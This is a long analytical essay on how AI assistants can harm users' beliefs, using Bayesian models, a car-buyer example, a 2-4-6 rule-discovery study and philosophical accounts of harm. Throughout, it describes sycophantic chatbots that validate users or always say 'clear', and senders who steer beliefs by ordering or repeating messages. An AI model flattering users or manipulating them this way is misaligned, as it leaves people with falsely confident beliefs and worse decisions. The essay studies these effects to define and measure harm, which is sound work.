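It is less clear that the prosecutor has harmed the judge. With no evidence, the judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100. With the slanted investigation, the judge correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, still 70 in total, and the judge's expected Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.15. The judge does worse only in comparison with a perfect investigation, which would have made every verdict correct and brought the Brier score to 0. The 30 innocent people in prison are clearly worse off, but a measure based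 only on the judge's beliefs and verdicts doesn't include the harm to them.

The same technique can reach the 1/99 limit exactly. Suppose a source always sends a certain message if a claim is true, and sends it 1 time in 99 if the claim is false. A Bayesian who starts at 0.5 and knows this policy moves to 0.99 on hearing the message. So when the claim is false, the source makes them 99% sure of it 1 time in 99, and no policy they understand can do so more often.

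### Evidence generated from the user's own guess

For a naive user, there is no such limit. Batista and Griffiths prove a surprising result about a chatbot that takes the user's stated hypothesis as true and generates examples from it. Let p(h) be the user's credence in hypothesis h. The user states a hypothesis h* drawn from these credences, and the chatbot produces an example d with probability p(d | h*). Averaged over what the user might have said, the probability of d is

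Σ p(d | h*) p(h*) = p(d)

This is exactly the probability that the user gave to seeing d. By Bayes' rule, their new credence in h is p(d | h) p(h)/p(d). Its average over all the examples they might get is

Σ p(d) × p(d | h) p(h)/p(d) = p(h) × Σ p(d | h) = p(h)

The sums in the second line run over d. On average, the user's credences stay where they were, however many rounds follow.

In the vaccine example, take a user with a credence of 0.6 in the falsehood. The chatbot's example supports the falsehood with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, which raises the credence to 0.692. Otherwise it falls to 0.5. The average is 0.52 × 0.692 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.6. (The sycophant in the simulation is more damaging. It always chooses a supporting report, which would raise the average to 0.615.)

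Individual users still become more certain, because each example moves them toward one hypothesis or another and nothing corrects them. Eventually almost every user is nearly certain of one of the hypotheses. Since the average credence can't change, the fraction who become certain of the falsehood equals their starting credence in it. If they start at 0.5, half end up certain of the truth and half certain of the falsehood. A survey of their average credence would show no change, but their average Brier score would have doubled from 0.25 to 0.5. A measure of harm therefore has to compare each person's credence with the truth before averaging.

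The naive user also gets no warning, because the examples arrive with exactly the probabilities that they expected.

Batista and Griffiths tested this idea with a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task, a rule-discovery experiment. The hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even, but most people guess something narrower, such as "even numbers increasing by two". Each participant saw 2-4-6 and then further sequences from a chatbot. In each of three rounds, they stated a hypothesis and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right.

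| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To match the person's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default behaviour, with no instructions about sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth group, the researchers told the chatbot to be enthusiastic and validating, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. More people dropped out of the random group than the others, but far too few to explain a fivefold difference.

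Here too, true information caused harm because of how it was selected. When the chatbot gave 8-10-12 to someone who had guessed "increasing by two", the sequence did fit the rule. The person needed a sequence that fitted the rule but not their guess.

The confidence results match the theory better than the discovery results do. People who saw matching sequences became more confident, and those who saw contradictory ones became much less confident. Among people who never found the rule, confidence also rose with matching sequences (by 10.5 points) and fell with contradictory ones (by 15.8). But the difference in discovery rates between matching and contradictory sequences (8.4% and 14.1%) could easily be due to chance. The strongest evidence that the default chatbot impeded discovery is the comparison with random sequences. Three rounds are also too few to show whether people would eventually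 become certain, as the theory predicts. And a number puzzle has much lower stakes than a question about one's health.

### Why harm is not the same as bad reasoning

The naive users in both models apply Bayes' rule perfectly at every step, yet half of those talking to the fully sycophantic chatbot end up at least 99% sure of a falsehood. If an assistant harmed a user's beliefs only by making the user reason badly, none of these naive users would count as harmed. Chandra and colleagues conclude that delusional spiraling should not be seen as a symptom of lazy or irrational thinking.

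Given the 1/99 limit, a rational user with an accurate view of the source is fairly safe from spirals. This gives some support to the objection that taking a chatbot to be impartial is itself bad reasoning. But Bayes' rule only determines how to revise a belief, and a user's starting beliefs about an assistant can be reasonable and still wrong. For example, according to PPC Land, OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that GPT-4o had become overly supportive in a disingenuous way. Someone who had used ChatGPT for months before that had good evidence about how much flattery to expect, but it came from a less flattering version.

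Bad reasoning can also protect people. Suppose a car buyer refuses on principle to believe anything a machine says. When the assistant says "clear" about every car, this buyer keeps the correct credence of 0.2, so the assistant doesn't harm them. The naive Bayesian reasons better but is harmed, because their credence falls to 0.053.

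## What becomes of the definition when users are not Bayesian?

The definition of harm still works when users are not Bayesian, because it requires only some rule that turns messages into credences, even a biased one. For example, a buyer who refuses to believe machines isn't following Bayes' rule, but we can still calculate what an assistant does to their credences. The main difference is that a well-informed Bayesian is guaranteed not to lose, in expectation, by listening to an assistant. Other people can expect to lose even if everything the assistant tells them is true and relevant.

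### What the message is worth and what the user makes of it

Amin and colleagues prove a theorem that splits the effect of assistance into two parts. Let H be what the user already knows and A the assistant's message. If the loss is the Brier score or log loss, then

benefit of assistance = v(A | H) − penalty

The first term is the marginal value of the message, which is how much it would lower the loss of someone who used it perfectly. The penalty measures how far the user falls short of perfect use. Let q be the credence that a Bayesian would form from H and A together, and let c be the user's actual credence. The penalty is the average of (c − q)² for the Brier score and the average KL divergence from q to c for log loss.

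The proof for the Brier score needs only the earlier formula for its expected value. Given any particular H and A, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (c − q)². Averaging the first term over H and A gives the loss of a Bayesian who has both, which is v(A | H) lower than the loss of a Bayesian who has only H. Averaging the second term gives the penalty. The proof makes no assumption about how the user arrived at c, so the theorem covers every kind of bias.

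Compared with silence, the harm of a message is the penalty from the user's misuse of it minus the marginal value of its information. An assistant does harm when the penalty is larger than that value.

The theorem assumes that without the assistant, the user would make the best possible use of H. Real people often don't, so they pay a penalty even in silence. Subtracting that penalty gives a more general formula:

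harm = penalty with the assistant − penalty without it − v(A | H)

An assistant can therefore help someone without telling them anything new, if it gets them to make better use of what they know.

### Counting one report twice

Suppose the car buyer has already read the mechanic's report and updated on it correctly. They then ask the assistant, which accurately repeats the report. The buyer doesn't realise that the assistant is relying on the same report, and treats its answer as a second opinion.

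After a "warning", the buyer's odds were already 2 to 1. If the buyer multiplies by the likelihood ratio of 8 again, the odds become 16 to 1 and the credence rises from 0.667 to 0.941. After a "clear", the same double counting lowers the credence from 0.053 to 0.012. The expected Brier score rises from 0.091 to 0.111, so the buyer's credences are less accurate on average, although nobody said anything false.

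The repeated report has a marginal value of zero, so all of the change is penalty:

0.24 × (0.941 − 0.667)² + 0.76 × (0.012 − 0.053)² = 0.019

If the assistant kept repeating the report and the buyer kept counting it as new evidence, the score would approach 0.120, the same as for a buyer who believes an assistant that exaggerates every report into a certainty.

The mistake can also cost money. If a faulty car is worth −20,000, a buyer should refuse even cars that get a "clear". A buyer who counts the "clear" twice buys them and loses 80 on average.

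Psychologists and economists call this mistake correlation neglect, which means treating pieces of evidence as independent when they share a source. The buyer's arithmetic would be right if a second mechanic had inspected the car independently, and the expected score would then fall to 0.060. Suppose the assistant sometimes passes on a second mechanic's report and sometimes repeats the first, and the buyer can't tell which. On the weighted average of the two scores, the assistant does harm if more than 62% of its answers are repeats.

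### Overlap between what people know and what an assistant knows

Amin and colleagues use a more general model to work out when a true, informative message makes people's judgements worse. In their model, a person estimates an unknown quantity from many small clues. The person and the AI have each seen some of the clues, and each reports the average of what they saw. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person had already seen.

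Write p, h and a for the precision of the prior, the person's information and the AI's information. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a higher number means better information. If the person neglects the overlap, their expected squared error is

1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a

Without the AI it is 1/(p + h). Comparing the two shows that the AI reduces the error only if

a > (p + h)(2λ − 1)

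If the overlap is less than one half, the right-hand side is negative and any AI helps. Above one half, a weak AI does harm because most of its evidence is evidence the person already has and counts again. For example, suppose p and h are both 1, so that the person's error without the AI is 0.500, and the overlap is two thirds. An AI with a precision of 0.3 raises the error to 0.510, but one with a precision of 1 lowers it to 0.481. If p and h are still 1 but the overlap is more than three quarters, any AI good enough to help the person would have a smaller error on its own than the person has with its help.

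A more capable AI system doesn't necessarily overlap less with what the person already knows. Amin and colleagues show that if it draws more clues at random from the same pool, the person already knows about the same share of them.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) points out that distrust can partly cancel out correlation neglect. Suppose the buyer gives the assistant a quarter of the weight it would deserve as an independent source, by raising its likelihood ratio to the power ¼. When the assistant repeats the report, the harm falls from 0.019 to 0.003. But if the assistant has a second mechanic's report, the same distrust removes more than half of the benefit to the buyer.

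In data from ChatBench, a collection of people's answers to questions with and without a chatbot's help, the paper finds that people gave the chatbots' information only about a quarter of the weight that a Bayesian would. The chatbots still raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. Trusting GPT-4o, the better chatbot, more, by the right amount, would have added about 2.6 points. But people answering test questions may have little information that overlaps with the chatbot's, while a doctor looking at the same scan as an AI has much more.

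### Reacting too much or too little

People can also misjudge the strength of a single message. They overreact if they change their beliefs more than Bayes' rule implies, and underreact if they change them less.

The decomposition gives a simple result for the Brier score. Suppose a buyer who knows only the prior hears the mechanic's report and moves k times as far as Bayes' rule requires. The gap between their credence and the correct one is then k − 1 times the correct move, so the penalty is (k − 1)² times the report's value v. The benefit of the report is

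v − (k − 1)²v = k(2 − k)v

A buyer whose belief moves only half as far as it should (k = ½) still gets 75% of the value. By this measure, the report harms only buyers whose beliefs move more than twice as far as they should.

In an individual decision, even a small overreaction can leave a user worse off. When a faulty car is worth −20,000, a buyer whose belief moves just 4% too far after a "clear" puts the chance of a fault below the threshold for buying, so they buy the car and lose 80 on average. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, explains that anyone who overreacts will do worse with information than without it in some decision, and that the possible loss has no limit.

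Underreaction is safer. Whitmeyer credits earlier economists with showing that people who always move a fixed fraction of the way toward the Bayesian credence do no worse on average with information than without it, though they may miss an opportunity. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about messages from a sender with its own aims, under a linear model of bias.

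More information can still be worse than less for someone who underreacts. Whitmeyer's example of this is abstract, but it translates to the car. Suppose a buyer always moves halfway. At the original prices, with a faulty car worth −3,000, the buyer refuses the 24 cars in 100 with a warning and gains 600 on average, as a Bayesian would. Now let the mechanic divide the warnings into two grades:

| Message | Faulty cars | Sound cars | Correct credence in a fault | This buyer's credence |
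|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe warning | 14 | 3 | 0.824 | 0.512 |
| Mild warning | 2 | 5 | 0.286 | 0.243 |
| Clear | 4 | 72 | 0.053 | 0.126 |

The buyer should refuse a car if their credence that it is bad is above 0.25. A mild warning should raise their credence past that threshold, but this buyer only reaches 0.243, so they buy the seven cars with mild warnings and lose 1,000 on them. The more detailed report therefore lowers their average gain from 600 to 590.

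Whitmeyer proves that this kind of problem is almost unavoidable. He considers every rule under which a person's credence depends only on what the Bayesian credence would have been. Bayes' rule is the only one with both of these properties:

- A more informative signal never lowers the person's expected payoff in any decision.
- Every real increase in information raises their expected payoff in some decision.

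A few other rules have only the first property. Someone who never changes their mind has it, because information makes no difference to them. Someone who avoids extreme credences, for example by treating every credence below 5% as 5%, also has it if there are only two possibilities.

If users are well-informed Bayesians, no policy is better for them than passing on the whole report accurately, whatever they have to decide. But for most biased users, there is some decision in which a vaguer answer would serve them better. An honest and complete answer may therefore not be the least harmful one, which matters for the choice of a baseline.

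### Whose beliefs should measure the loss?

There are two ways to value information for a user whose credences differ from the Bayesian ones. One is to calculate the payoff of their choices using the correct credences, which Whitmeyer calls paternalistic. The other, which is non-paternalistic, is to use the credences the user actually holds.

The two measures can differ on whether a message helped. The buyer who moves halfway loses 10 on average when the mechanic starts grading the warnings. By their own credences, though, the mildly suspect cars are worth buying, and the average gain rises from 376 to 378. The gap is much larger for the buyer who counts the "clear" twice when a faulty car is worth −20,000. By their own credences they gain 565 on average, but they actually lose 80.

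A definition of harm has to use the correct credences. People change their plans only when their new beliefs favour the change, so by those beliefs the new plan is always at least as good as the old one. Whitmeyer concludes that some information then always looks better than none. If we measured harm by the user's own final beliefs, we could never find that an assistant had led someone into a worse decision than they would have made if it had said nothing, and we would count a successful deception as a benefit.

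Using the user's own beliefs respects their judgement, and an evaluator can ask about those beliefs without knowing the truth. But even from the user's own point of view, more information isn't always better than less. Whitmeyer proves that, among the same class of rules, more information is never worse than less, and strictly better for some decision, only if the distortion is affine. With two possibilities, this means multiplying every Bayesian credence by one constant and adding another. Moving halfway toward the Bayesian credence is an example.

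Choosing the correct credences also has drawbacks. These credences can be hard to find, and the measure can favour keeping true information from people who want it. For example, the buyer who moves halfway would prefer the graded warnings, but an assistant that minimized the buyer's expected loss would hide the grades.

### Why order and packaging matter

A Bayesian reaches the same belief whether two pieces of evidence arrive together or one at a time, since their likelihood ratios multiply either way. Kobayashi (2026), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, calls an updating rule with this property divisible, following earlier work by Martin Cripps.

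Moving halfway is not divisible. Suppose two independent mechanics have inspected the car, and one reports a "warning" and the other a "clear". A Bayesian ends up with a credence of 0.308, however the news arrives. The buyer who moves halfway ends up with one of three credences:

| How the assistant presents the two reports | Credence in a fault |
|---|---|
| Both in one message | 0.254 |
| The "warning", then the "clear" | 0.289 |
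| The "clear", then the "warning" | 0.331 |

If this buyer would refuse a car at a credence of 0.3 or more, an assistant could decide the sale by choosing the order.

Some biases are divisible. A common model of biased updating, named after the economist David Grether, is

new odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

With α = 1, the rule is divisible for any β. People who follow it give every message too much or too little weight, but the order and grouping of the messages don't matter. With α below 1, they give too little weight to their prior beliefs, a bias called base-rate neglect, so even an empty message changes their credence. If α is ½, an empty reply moves the car buyer's odds from 1:4 to 1:2, a credence of 0.333. The expected Brier score rises from 0.160 to 0.178, so the empty reply does almost as much harm as the double-counted report.

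Kobayashi applies this to the prosecutor who wants convictions. If the judge neglects base rates, the prosecutor can send one empty message after another until the judge's credence in guilt is close to one half. A slightly incriminating investigation is then enough to convict, so the prosecutor can win nearly every case. Kobayashi acknowledges that this extreme outcome may seem unnatural, and suggests limiting the number of steps or using a different rule. The example is probably best read as a warning about applying a simple model of bias repeatedly in a long conversation.

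His main theorem is more general. Under some technical conditions, the receiver's rule is divisible if and only if a sender gets the same results from a single message as from a sequence, whatever the sender wants and whatever the receiver has to decide. If the rule isn't divisible, then for some aim, sending messages in stages works strictly better than sending one. Yang and Yang (2026) prove a similar result by a different method in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*.

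Staged messages can also benefit the receiver. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2026) studies a sender who wants exactly what the receiver wants. If the receiver underreacts, the sender can gain by repeating true evidence. Suppose an assistant has opened the gearbox and knows that it is sound, and the buyer again moves halfway with each message. Their credence in a fault falls from 0.2 to 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.025. If a faulty car is worth −20,000, the buyer will purchase the car only after hearing the same fact three times.

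Repetition can therefore help one user and harm another. Here are the expected Brier scores for two buyers who both mistake a repeat of the mechanic's report for new evidence:

| Buyer | Report heard once | Report heard twice |
|---|---|---|
| Gives each message its full weight | 0.091 | 0.111 |
| Moves halfway with each message | 0.108 | 0.092 |

In the second case, two mistakes almost cancel out. (Whether an assistant should exploit one mistake to correct another is a separate question from whether the buyer's score improves.)

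The two biases also differ in how much they expose people to manipulation. Azrieli and Das point out that if a claim is false, a sender can't raise the average credence of someone who always moves a fixed fraction of the way. If that person starts at 0.5, they can therefore reach 99% certainty of the falsehood at most 51% of the time (0.5/0.99), compared with about 1% for an informed Bayesian. But a sender who can send many correlated messages can lead someone with correlation neglect to essentially any belief, according to a 2022 result by Gilat Levy and colleagues that Azrieli and Das cite.

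The user model in a definition of harm may therefore need the whole conversation as its input. The facts the assistant conveyed are enough only if the user's updating rule is divisible. The model also has to specify when the bias operates. Azrieli and Das note that the order of the information would stop mattering if people reasoned correctly throughout a conversation and distorted only their final conclusion.

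### An assistant that knows the facts but not the user

Most people who consult an assistant also have other sources. Kornemann (2026), in *Robustly Non-Harmful Information for Biased Learners*, asks whether someone who provides information can be sure of doing no harm when the receiver misunderstands those other sources. The receiver in his model applies Bayes' rule and understands the new source perfectly, but holds a false assumption about the others and never revises it.

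His example is about investments, but a similar one works for car repairs. Suppose the gearbox and the brakes each cost 1,000 to repair. A garage honestly quotes 1,000 for the gearbox and 2,000 for both jobs. The buyer wrongly believes that this garage inflates the gearbox part of its quotes by a quarter, and concludes that the true cost is 800 for the gearbox and 1,000 for the brakes.

The assistant now tells the buyer, correctly, that the true total is 2,000. The buyer believes it and has to find another 200 somewhere. They are fairly sure about the gearbox, so most of the difference goes to the brakes. The garage's total also turns out to be no higher than the true one, which suggests to the buyer that there was less gearbox cost to inflate. In Kornemann's model, where the receiver looks for the estimates that best fit all the figures, the result is:

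| What the assistant says | Gearbox estimate | Brakes estimate | Distance from the true costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 800 | 1,000 | 200 |
| The true total | 769 | 1,231 | 326 |
| The true gearbox cost | 1,000 | 750 | 250 |
| Both true costs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The last column is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared errors. The buyer's estimate of the total improves from 1,800 to exactly 2,000. Kornemann proves that a correctly understood source never moves people further from the truth about the thing it measures. The damage comes from the changes they make to their other beliefs to keep them all consistent.

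So a new source of this kind can't do harm if there is only one unknown. (The double-counted report did harm with one unknown, but that buyer misunderstood the assistant's message itself.) Kornemann shows that with two or more unknowns, every possible source harms someone who misunderstands their other sources in a particular way.

A provider that knows exactly how the receiver interprets the other sources can always choose a message that does no harm, even if it doesn't know what those sources really measure. It does this by finding a combination of the unknowns that the receiver learns about independently of everything else. Without knowing the receiver's interpretation, the provider can't rule out harm even if it knows exactly what the sources measure, because for any message, some misunderstanding would make it harmful.

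These results concern the worst case, so they don't show how often correct information backfires. Kornemann proves that harm is possible however small the misunderstanding, but he notes that the harm shrinks as the misunderstanding does. The model describes where beliefs settle after a great deal of evidence, and it assumes people never question their view of a source. A buyer who learned the true total might instead start to wonder whether the garage inflates its quotes at all.

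Even so, the results suggest that checking that everything an assistant says is true and clearly worded is not enough to make it safe. The assistant in the repair example would pass that check. Telling the buyer that the garage's quotes were honest would have been better, but an assistant would need some model of the buyer to know to say so.

### People with no stable credences

In all these models, the user has a definite credence at each moment, even if it is wrong. But many people have never considered how likely a gearbox fault is, and might say 10% or 40% depending on how someone asked.

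One way to represent a non-Bayesian user is with a range of credences. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists imprecise credences among the conditions under which the guarantee about free information fails. They can also leave an evaluator unable to say whether an assistant did harm, unless there is a reason to prefer one starting credence in the range. Suppose a buyer's credence in a fault is anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4, and a sycophantic assistant says "clear" about every car. If the buyer takes this for an honest report, the range becomes 0.024 to 0.129. Starting from 0.1, the expected Brier score gets worse by 0.021. Starting from 0.4, it improves by 0.035, because the buyer's credence was too high and the assistant's answer happens to lower it.

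The other approach is to score what people do. The theorem of Amin and colleagues holds for any rule that turns information into a response, and the response can be a number that someone makes up on the spot. If the numbers vary at random, the variation adds to the expected loss:

average of (c − q)² = (average c − q)² + variance of c

A buyer might give a probability of 0 half the time and 0.4 the other half, regardless of the car. Their average answer is the correct prior, 0.2, but their expected Brier score is 0.200 instead of 0.160. An assistant that led them to say 0.2 every time would lower their expected score by 0.04 without telling them anything about a particular car.

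An evaluator can also measure harm from users' choices instead of their stated probabilities. Someone who can't give a probability still buys the car or walks away, and comparing the average payoffs of buyers with and without the assistant requires no credences. But this measures harm only for decisions that people face, and a different wording of the question might have produced different answers or choices. A user who forms an opinion only when asked, and is never asked, gives no response to score.

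## Harm compared with what, and judged by whose truth?

An evaluator who compares buyers with and without an assistant has to decide what happens to the buyers without one. They might hear nothing, get an honest answer from someone else, or find out for themselves. Whether the assistant counts as harmful or beneficial can depend on this baseline, and also on whose probabilities the evaluator treats as correct.

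### The counterfactual comparative account

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the counterfactual comparative account, which asks whether someone would have been better off without an action, into a formula. They compare what each person got with what they would have got under a chosen default action:

harm = average of max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)

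benefit = average of max(0, actual utility − utility under the default)

"Counterfactual Harm" proves that benefit minus harm equals the change in expected utility. Its example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both lead to 80% survival, but the first harms nobody, while the second kills some patients who would have recovered without it, and they make up 10% of everyone treated.

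The template for epistemic harm gives only the net of harm and benefit. In the car example, counting harm alone surprisingly makes honesty look almost as bad as flattery. Compared with silence, the assistant that always says "clear" harms naive buyers by 0.052 on the Brier score and benefits them by 0.030. The honest assistant harms them by 0.043, because the mechanic is sometimes wrong, and benefits them by 0.111. Richens and colleagues suggest giving harm extra weight, as doctors do, but an assistant that weighted harm more than about 2.6 times as heavily as benefit would withhold an honest report.

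The separate parts are also hard to measure, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the assistant. A trial of either treatment would show 50% survival without it and 80% with it. Given those figures, the share of all patients who would have lived without the treatment but die with it could be anywhere from zero to 20%.

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) addresses this problem for systems that require an expert to choose from a short list of answers. The system harms an expert who would have been right alone but is wrong with the list. Researchers can estimate how often this happens from experts' unaided answers if they assume that shortening a list never makes an expert wrong as long as the right answer stays on it. No experiment can verify that assumption, and a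 weaker, testable one gives only upper and lower bounds on how often the harm occurs. An evaluator who needs only the net harm can avoid the problem by randomly assigning people to work with or without the assistant.

### Silence or an honest answer?

Here is the net harm to buyers on the Brier score under two baselines. Negative numbers are benefits.

| Assistant's policy | Buyer | Harm against silence | Harm against the honest report |
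|---|---|---|---|
| Always "clear" | Naive | 0.022 | 0.090 |
| Always "clear" | Informed | 0 | 0.069 |
| Half the warnings changed to "clear" | Naive | −0.024 | 0.045 |
| Half the warnings changed to "clear" | Informed | −0.030 | 0.039 |

The silence baseline fits the idea that harming people means leaving them worse off than if one had stayed away. The honest baseline fits the idea that someone who asks a question is owed the answer. The two baselines differ most clearly on the assistant that hides half the warnings, which helps buyers compared with silence but harms them compared with an honest answer.

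Eggleston (2025) discusses a similar case from Alastair Norcross in *Some Acts Really Harm*. A woman faces a hundred buttons that control a victim's pain. If she presses nothing, he suffers the maximum. Button 99 reduces his pain very slightly, and button 0 prevents it altogether. She presses 99. Norcross finds it absurd that she has benefited him compared with doing nothing. He concludes that harm is always relative to an alternative, and that the context of the conversation determines which alternative is appropriate. Eggleston disputes the verdict on the button case and defends the ordinary view that some acts simply harm people. In *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, Thieme lets the relevant alternatives depend on the question a situation raises.

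The informed buyer who always hears "clear" has beliefs no worse than before, but the assistant had a useful report and didn't pass it on. It is unclear whether that is a harm or only a missed benefit. Philosophers usually discuss this with a story in which Batman considers giving Robin some golf clubs and then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the comparative account implies that Batman harmed him, which sounds wrong.

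*Harming by Failing to Benefit* (2017) accepts that failing to benefit someone can harm them, and classifies such cases as preventive harm. *Harming as making worse off* counts an event as harmful only if it makes a person as badly off as they are, not if it merely allows this. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) separates whether a harm exists from who is responsible for it.

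Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, add a default level of utility. On their definition, an action harms someone only if it causes a worse outcome than an alternative would have and leaves them below the default. Robin has no claim to golf clubs, so going without them doesn't put him below the default. It would if Batman were a professional golfer who had bought clubs every season for Robin, his caddy. They also think that leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

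This seems a good way to think about assistants. Someone who asks what the mechanic's report says can reasonably expect an answer, so withholding one is a harm. It is less clear what an assistant owes a buyer who asks only about fuel consumption. A baseline of full honesty would also need a limit, since almost any answer could include more.

Richens and colleagues define harm by comparison with a default action, and Beckers and colleagues object to this. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor did not depart from it and so did no harm by this definition, although the patient was clearly harmed. Richens and colleagues would answer that, given how the question is worded, the treatment should be compared with no treatment.

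The honest baseline also gives an honest assistant a harm of exactly zero, even when the assistant passes on a mistaken "clear" and the buyer ends up with a broken gearbox.

In practice, an evaluator can report harm relative to both silence and an honest answer. The first comparison shows whether users would do better not to ask, and the second shows how much harm the assistant does by departing from honesty.

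### What users would have found out alone

Silence is often an unrealistic baseline, because people who don't ask an assistant may look elsewhere. Suppose that without the assistant, half of all buyers would have got the mechanic's report from the seller and the rest would have learned nothing. Their expected Brier score would then be 0.126. If naive buyers instead believe an assistant that hides half the warnings, their score is 0.136. The assistant harms them by 0.011 against this baseline, although it looked beneficial against silence.

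This baseline has its own weakness. Richens and colleagues describe a thief, Alice, who robs Bob just before another thief would have. Bob would have lost his property anyway, so a simple comparison implies that Alice did not harm him. By the same reasoning, a flattering chatbot would be harmless if its users would otherwise have asked another flattering chatbot, and if every chatbot flattered its users, none would be harmful.

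Richens and colleagues deal with the robbery by keeping the second thief's actual behaviour, which was to steal nothing. For the chatbots, this amounts to a comparison with silence. Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* defends another version of the comparative account meant to solve this problem.

*Does AI Help or Harm?* analyses what happens when advice changes how much people investigate for themselves. Its users are Bayesians who understand the advice perfectly. They receive it free, decide how much more information to gather, and then act. Gross utility is the expected payoff of the final action, and net utility is that payoff minus the cost of investigating. The paper assumes that this cost rises with the expected reduction in the user's uncertainty. In the main examples, the measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, the expected log loss of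 someone whose credences are correct.

If there are only two possible states of the world, advice can never lower gross utility, for any set of actions, any payoffs and any cost of the assumed type. With two states there is only one distinction to investigate, so advice can change how much the user investigates but can't divert them from one distinction to another. Advice therefore can't make an informed buyer's decisions worse on average if the buyer cares only about whether the gearbox is faulty.

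The guarantee fails when there are three states. In the paper's example, 30% of patients are low-risk, 60% have a condition that makes treatment dangerous, and 10% are severely ill. Treatment is worth 1, −3 and 3 to these groups, and no treatment is worth 0. An AI system always correctly tells the doctor whether the patient is severely ill.

| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients treated | 44% | 0% |
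| Patients treated despite the danger | 1.4% | 0% |
| Severely ill patients treated | 86% | 100% |
| Gross utility | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Cost of investigating | 0.244 | 0 |
| Net utility | 0.120 | 0.300 |

Without the AI, the doctor investigates and finds some of the low-risk patients whom treatment would help. Once the AI has ruled out severe illness, treatment would harm two thirds of the remaining patients, and finding the others is no longer worth the effort, so the doctor stops looking and treats none of them. Gross utility falls by 17.6%, even though the AI is perfectly accurate and the doctor is perfectly rational. Similarly, a reassuring answer about the gearbox might lead a car buyer to end an inspection that would have revealed bad brakes.

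Net utility more than doubles. The doctor saves effort, but the low-risk patients lose a treatment that would have helped them, so whether the AI did harm depends on whose interests count. A measure of harm to decisions should use gross utility, though someone who investigates on their own behalf and would rather save the time could fairly object.

The rise in net utility depends on how the cost of investigation is defined. With entropy costs, advice never raises the average cost of a given investigation, so free advice never lowers net utility. With a quadratic measure of uncertainty, advice can raise that cost. In an example with the same payoffs but a different prior and signal, gross utility falls from 1.11 to 0.86 and net utility from 0.63 to 0.50. Good's result on free information doesn't apply here, because the advice changes the cost of the user's later investigation.

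More informative advice isn't always safer, either. Wherever harmful advice exists, the paper constructs a series of increasingly informative signals along which gross utility first falls and then rises. It can fall because a partial answer can lead the doctor to stop investigating, even when the answer is less useful than what the investigation would have found. Advice that revealed the whole truth could do no damage, since the doctor would have nothing left to find out.

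### Whose probabilities?

All these comparisons use the real rate of faults, which is part of the example. For a real question, the evaluator needs a standard of truth. Let p be the user's credence before the message, c their credence afterwards, and s the probability that the standard gives. The measured harm on the Brier score is

(c − s)² − (p − s)²

This is positive if s is closer to p than to c, so whether a message counts as a harm depends only on which side of the midpoint between p and c the standard lies. For the naive buyer who moves from 0.2 to 0.053, the midpoint is 0.126. If q is the real probability, the error in the measured harm is 2(c − p)(q − s), so the same mistake in the standard causes a larger error the further an assistant has moved someone.

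Known facts are the safest standard of truth, and researchers can get them by inventing a case or by asking questions with settled answers. But an assistant that does well on settled questions may do badly on the open ones that people most need help with.

Later outcomes cover more questions, but they take time and are often known only for some users. Usually only the buyer of a car eventually finds out whether its gearbox is faulty. An assistant that falsely warned users about every car could put off every buyer, leaving no outcomes to show that the warnings were false.

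Expert consensus can be available before outcomes are known, and for questions that no single outcome will settle. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues that it is harder to use than it looks. Unanimity is rare, and experts sometimes agree to a common position for practical reasons while still doubting it. The size of a majority doesn't show how good the experts' reasons are.

Consensus also changes. In the early 1880s, a standard based on the consensus in physics would have counted persuading someone that there was no ether as harm. The philosopher Peter Vickers has listed 30 scientific facts that he expects to last, such as that the Sun is a star. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* replies that such facts are too few, and mostly too far from politics, to show whether a system is reliable about disputed questions.

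### When the assistant is confidently wrong

The assistant's own credence is the easiest standard to use, because it is available for every question. Suppose an assistant wrongly believes that the manufacturer has replaced nearly all the faulty gearboxes, so its credence in a fault is 0.02. The buyer starts with a credence of 0.2, which is the real fault rate, then believes the assistant and moves to 0.02. The real harm is (0.02 − 0.2)² ≈ 0.032. Measured against the assistant's credence, the buyer's error falls from 0.18 to zero, which counts as a benefit of 0.032.

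When a user starts with the right credence and adopts the assistant's wrong one, the measured benefit is exactly as large as the real harm. An assistant trained to do well on this measure would learn to spread its errors, and would raise its score most by persuading the people who disagreed with it most.

The assistant would also have little reason to send users to a better source. If it told the buyer to read the mechanic's report, the buyer's expected Brier score would actually improve by 0.069. The assistant would estimate the improvement at less than 0.001, because it expects most warnings to be false alarms.

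*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* defines harm using an AI system's own model of the world. It calls a system "grounded" if its beliefs about the effects of its decisions match the real effects. An assistant's credences would be a good standard for judging harm to a user's beliefs if the assistant were grounded on every question, but we can't assume this when the worry is that the assistant may be wrong.

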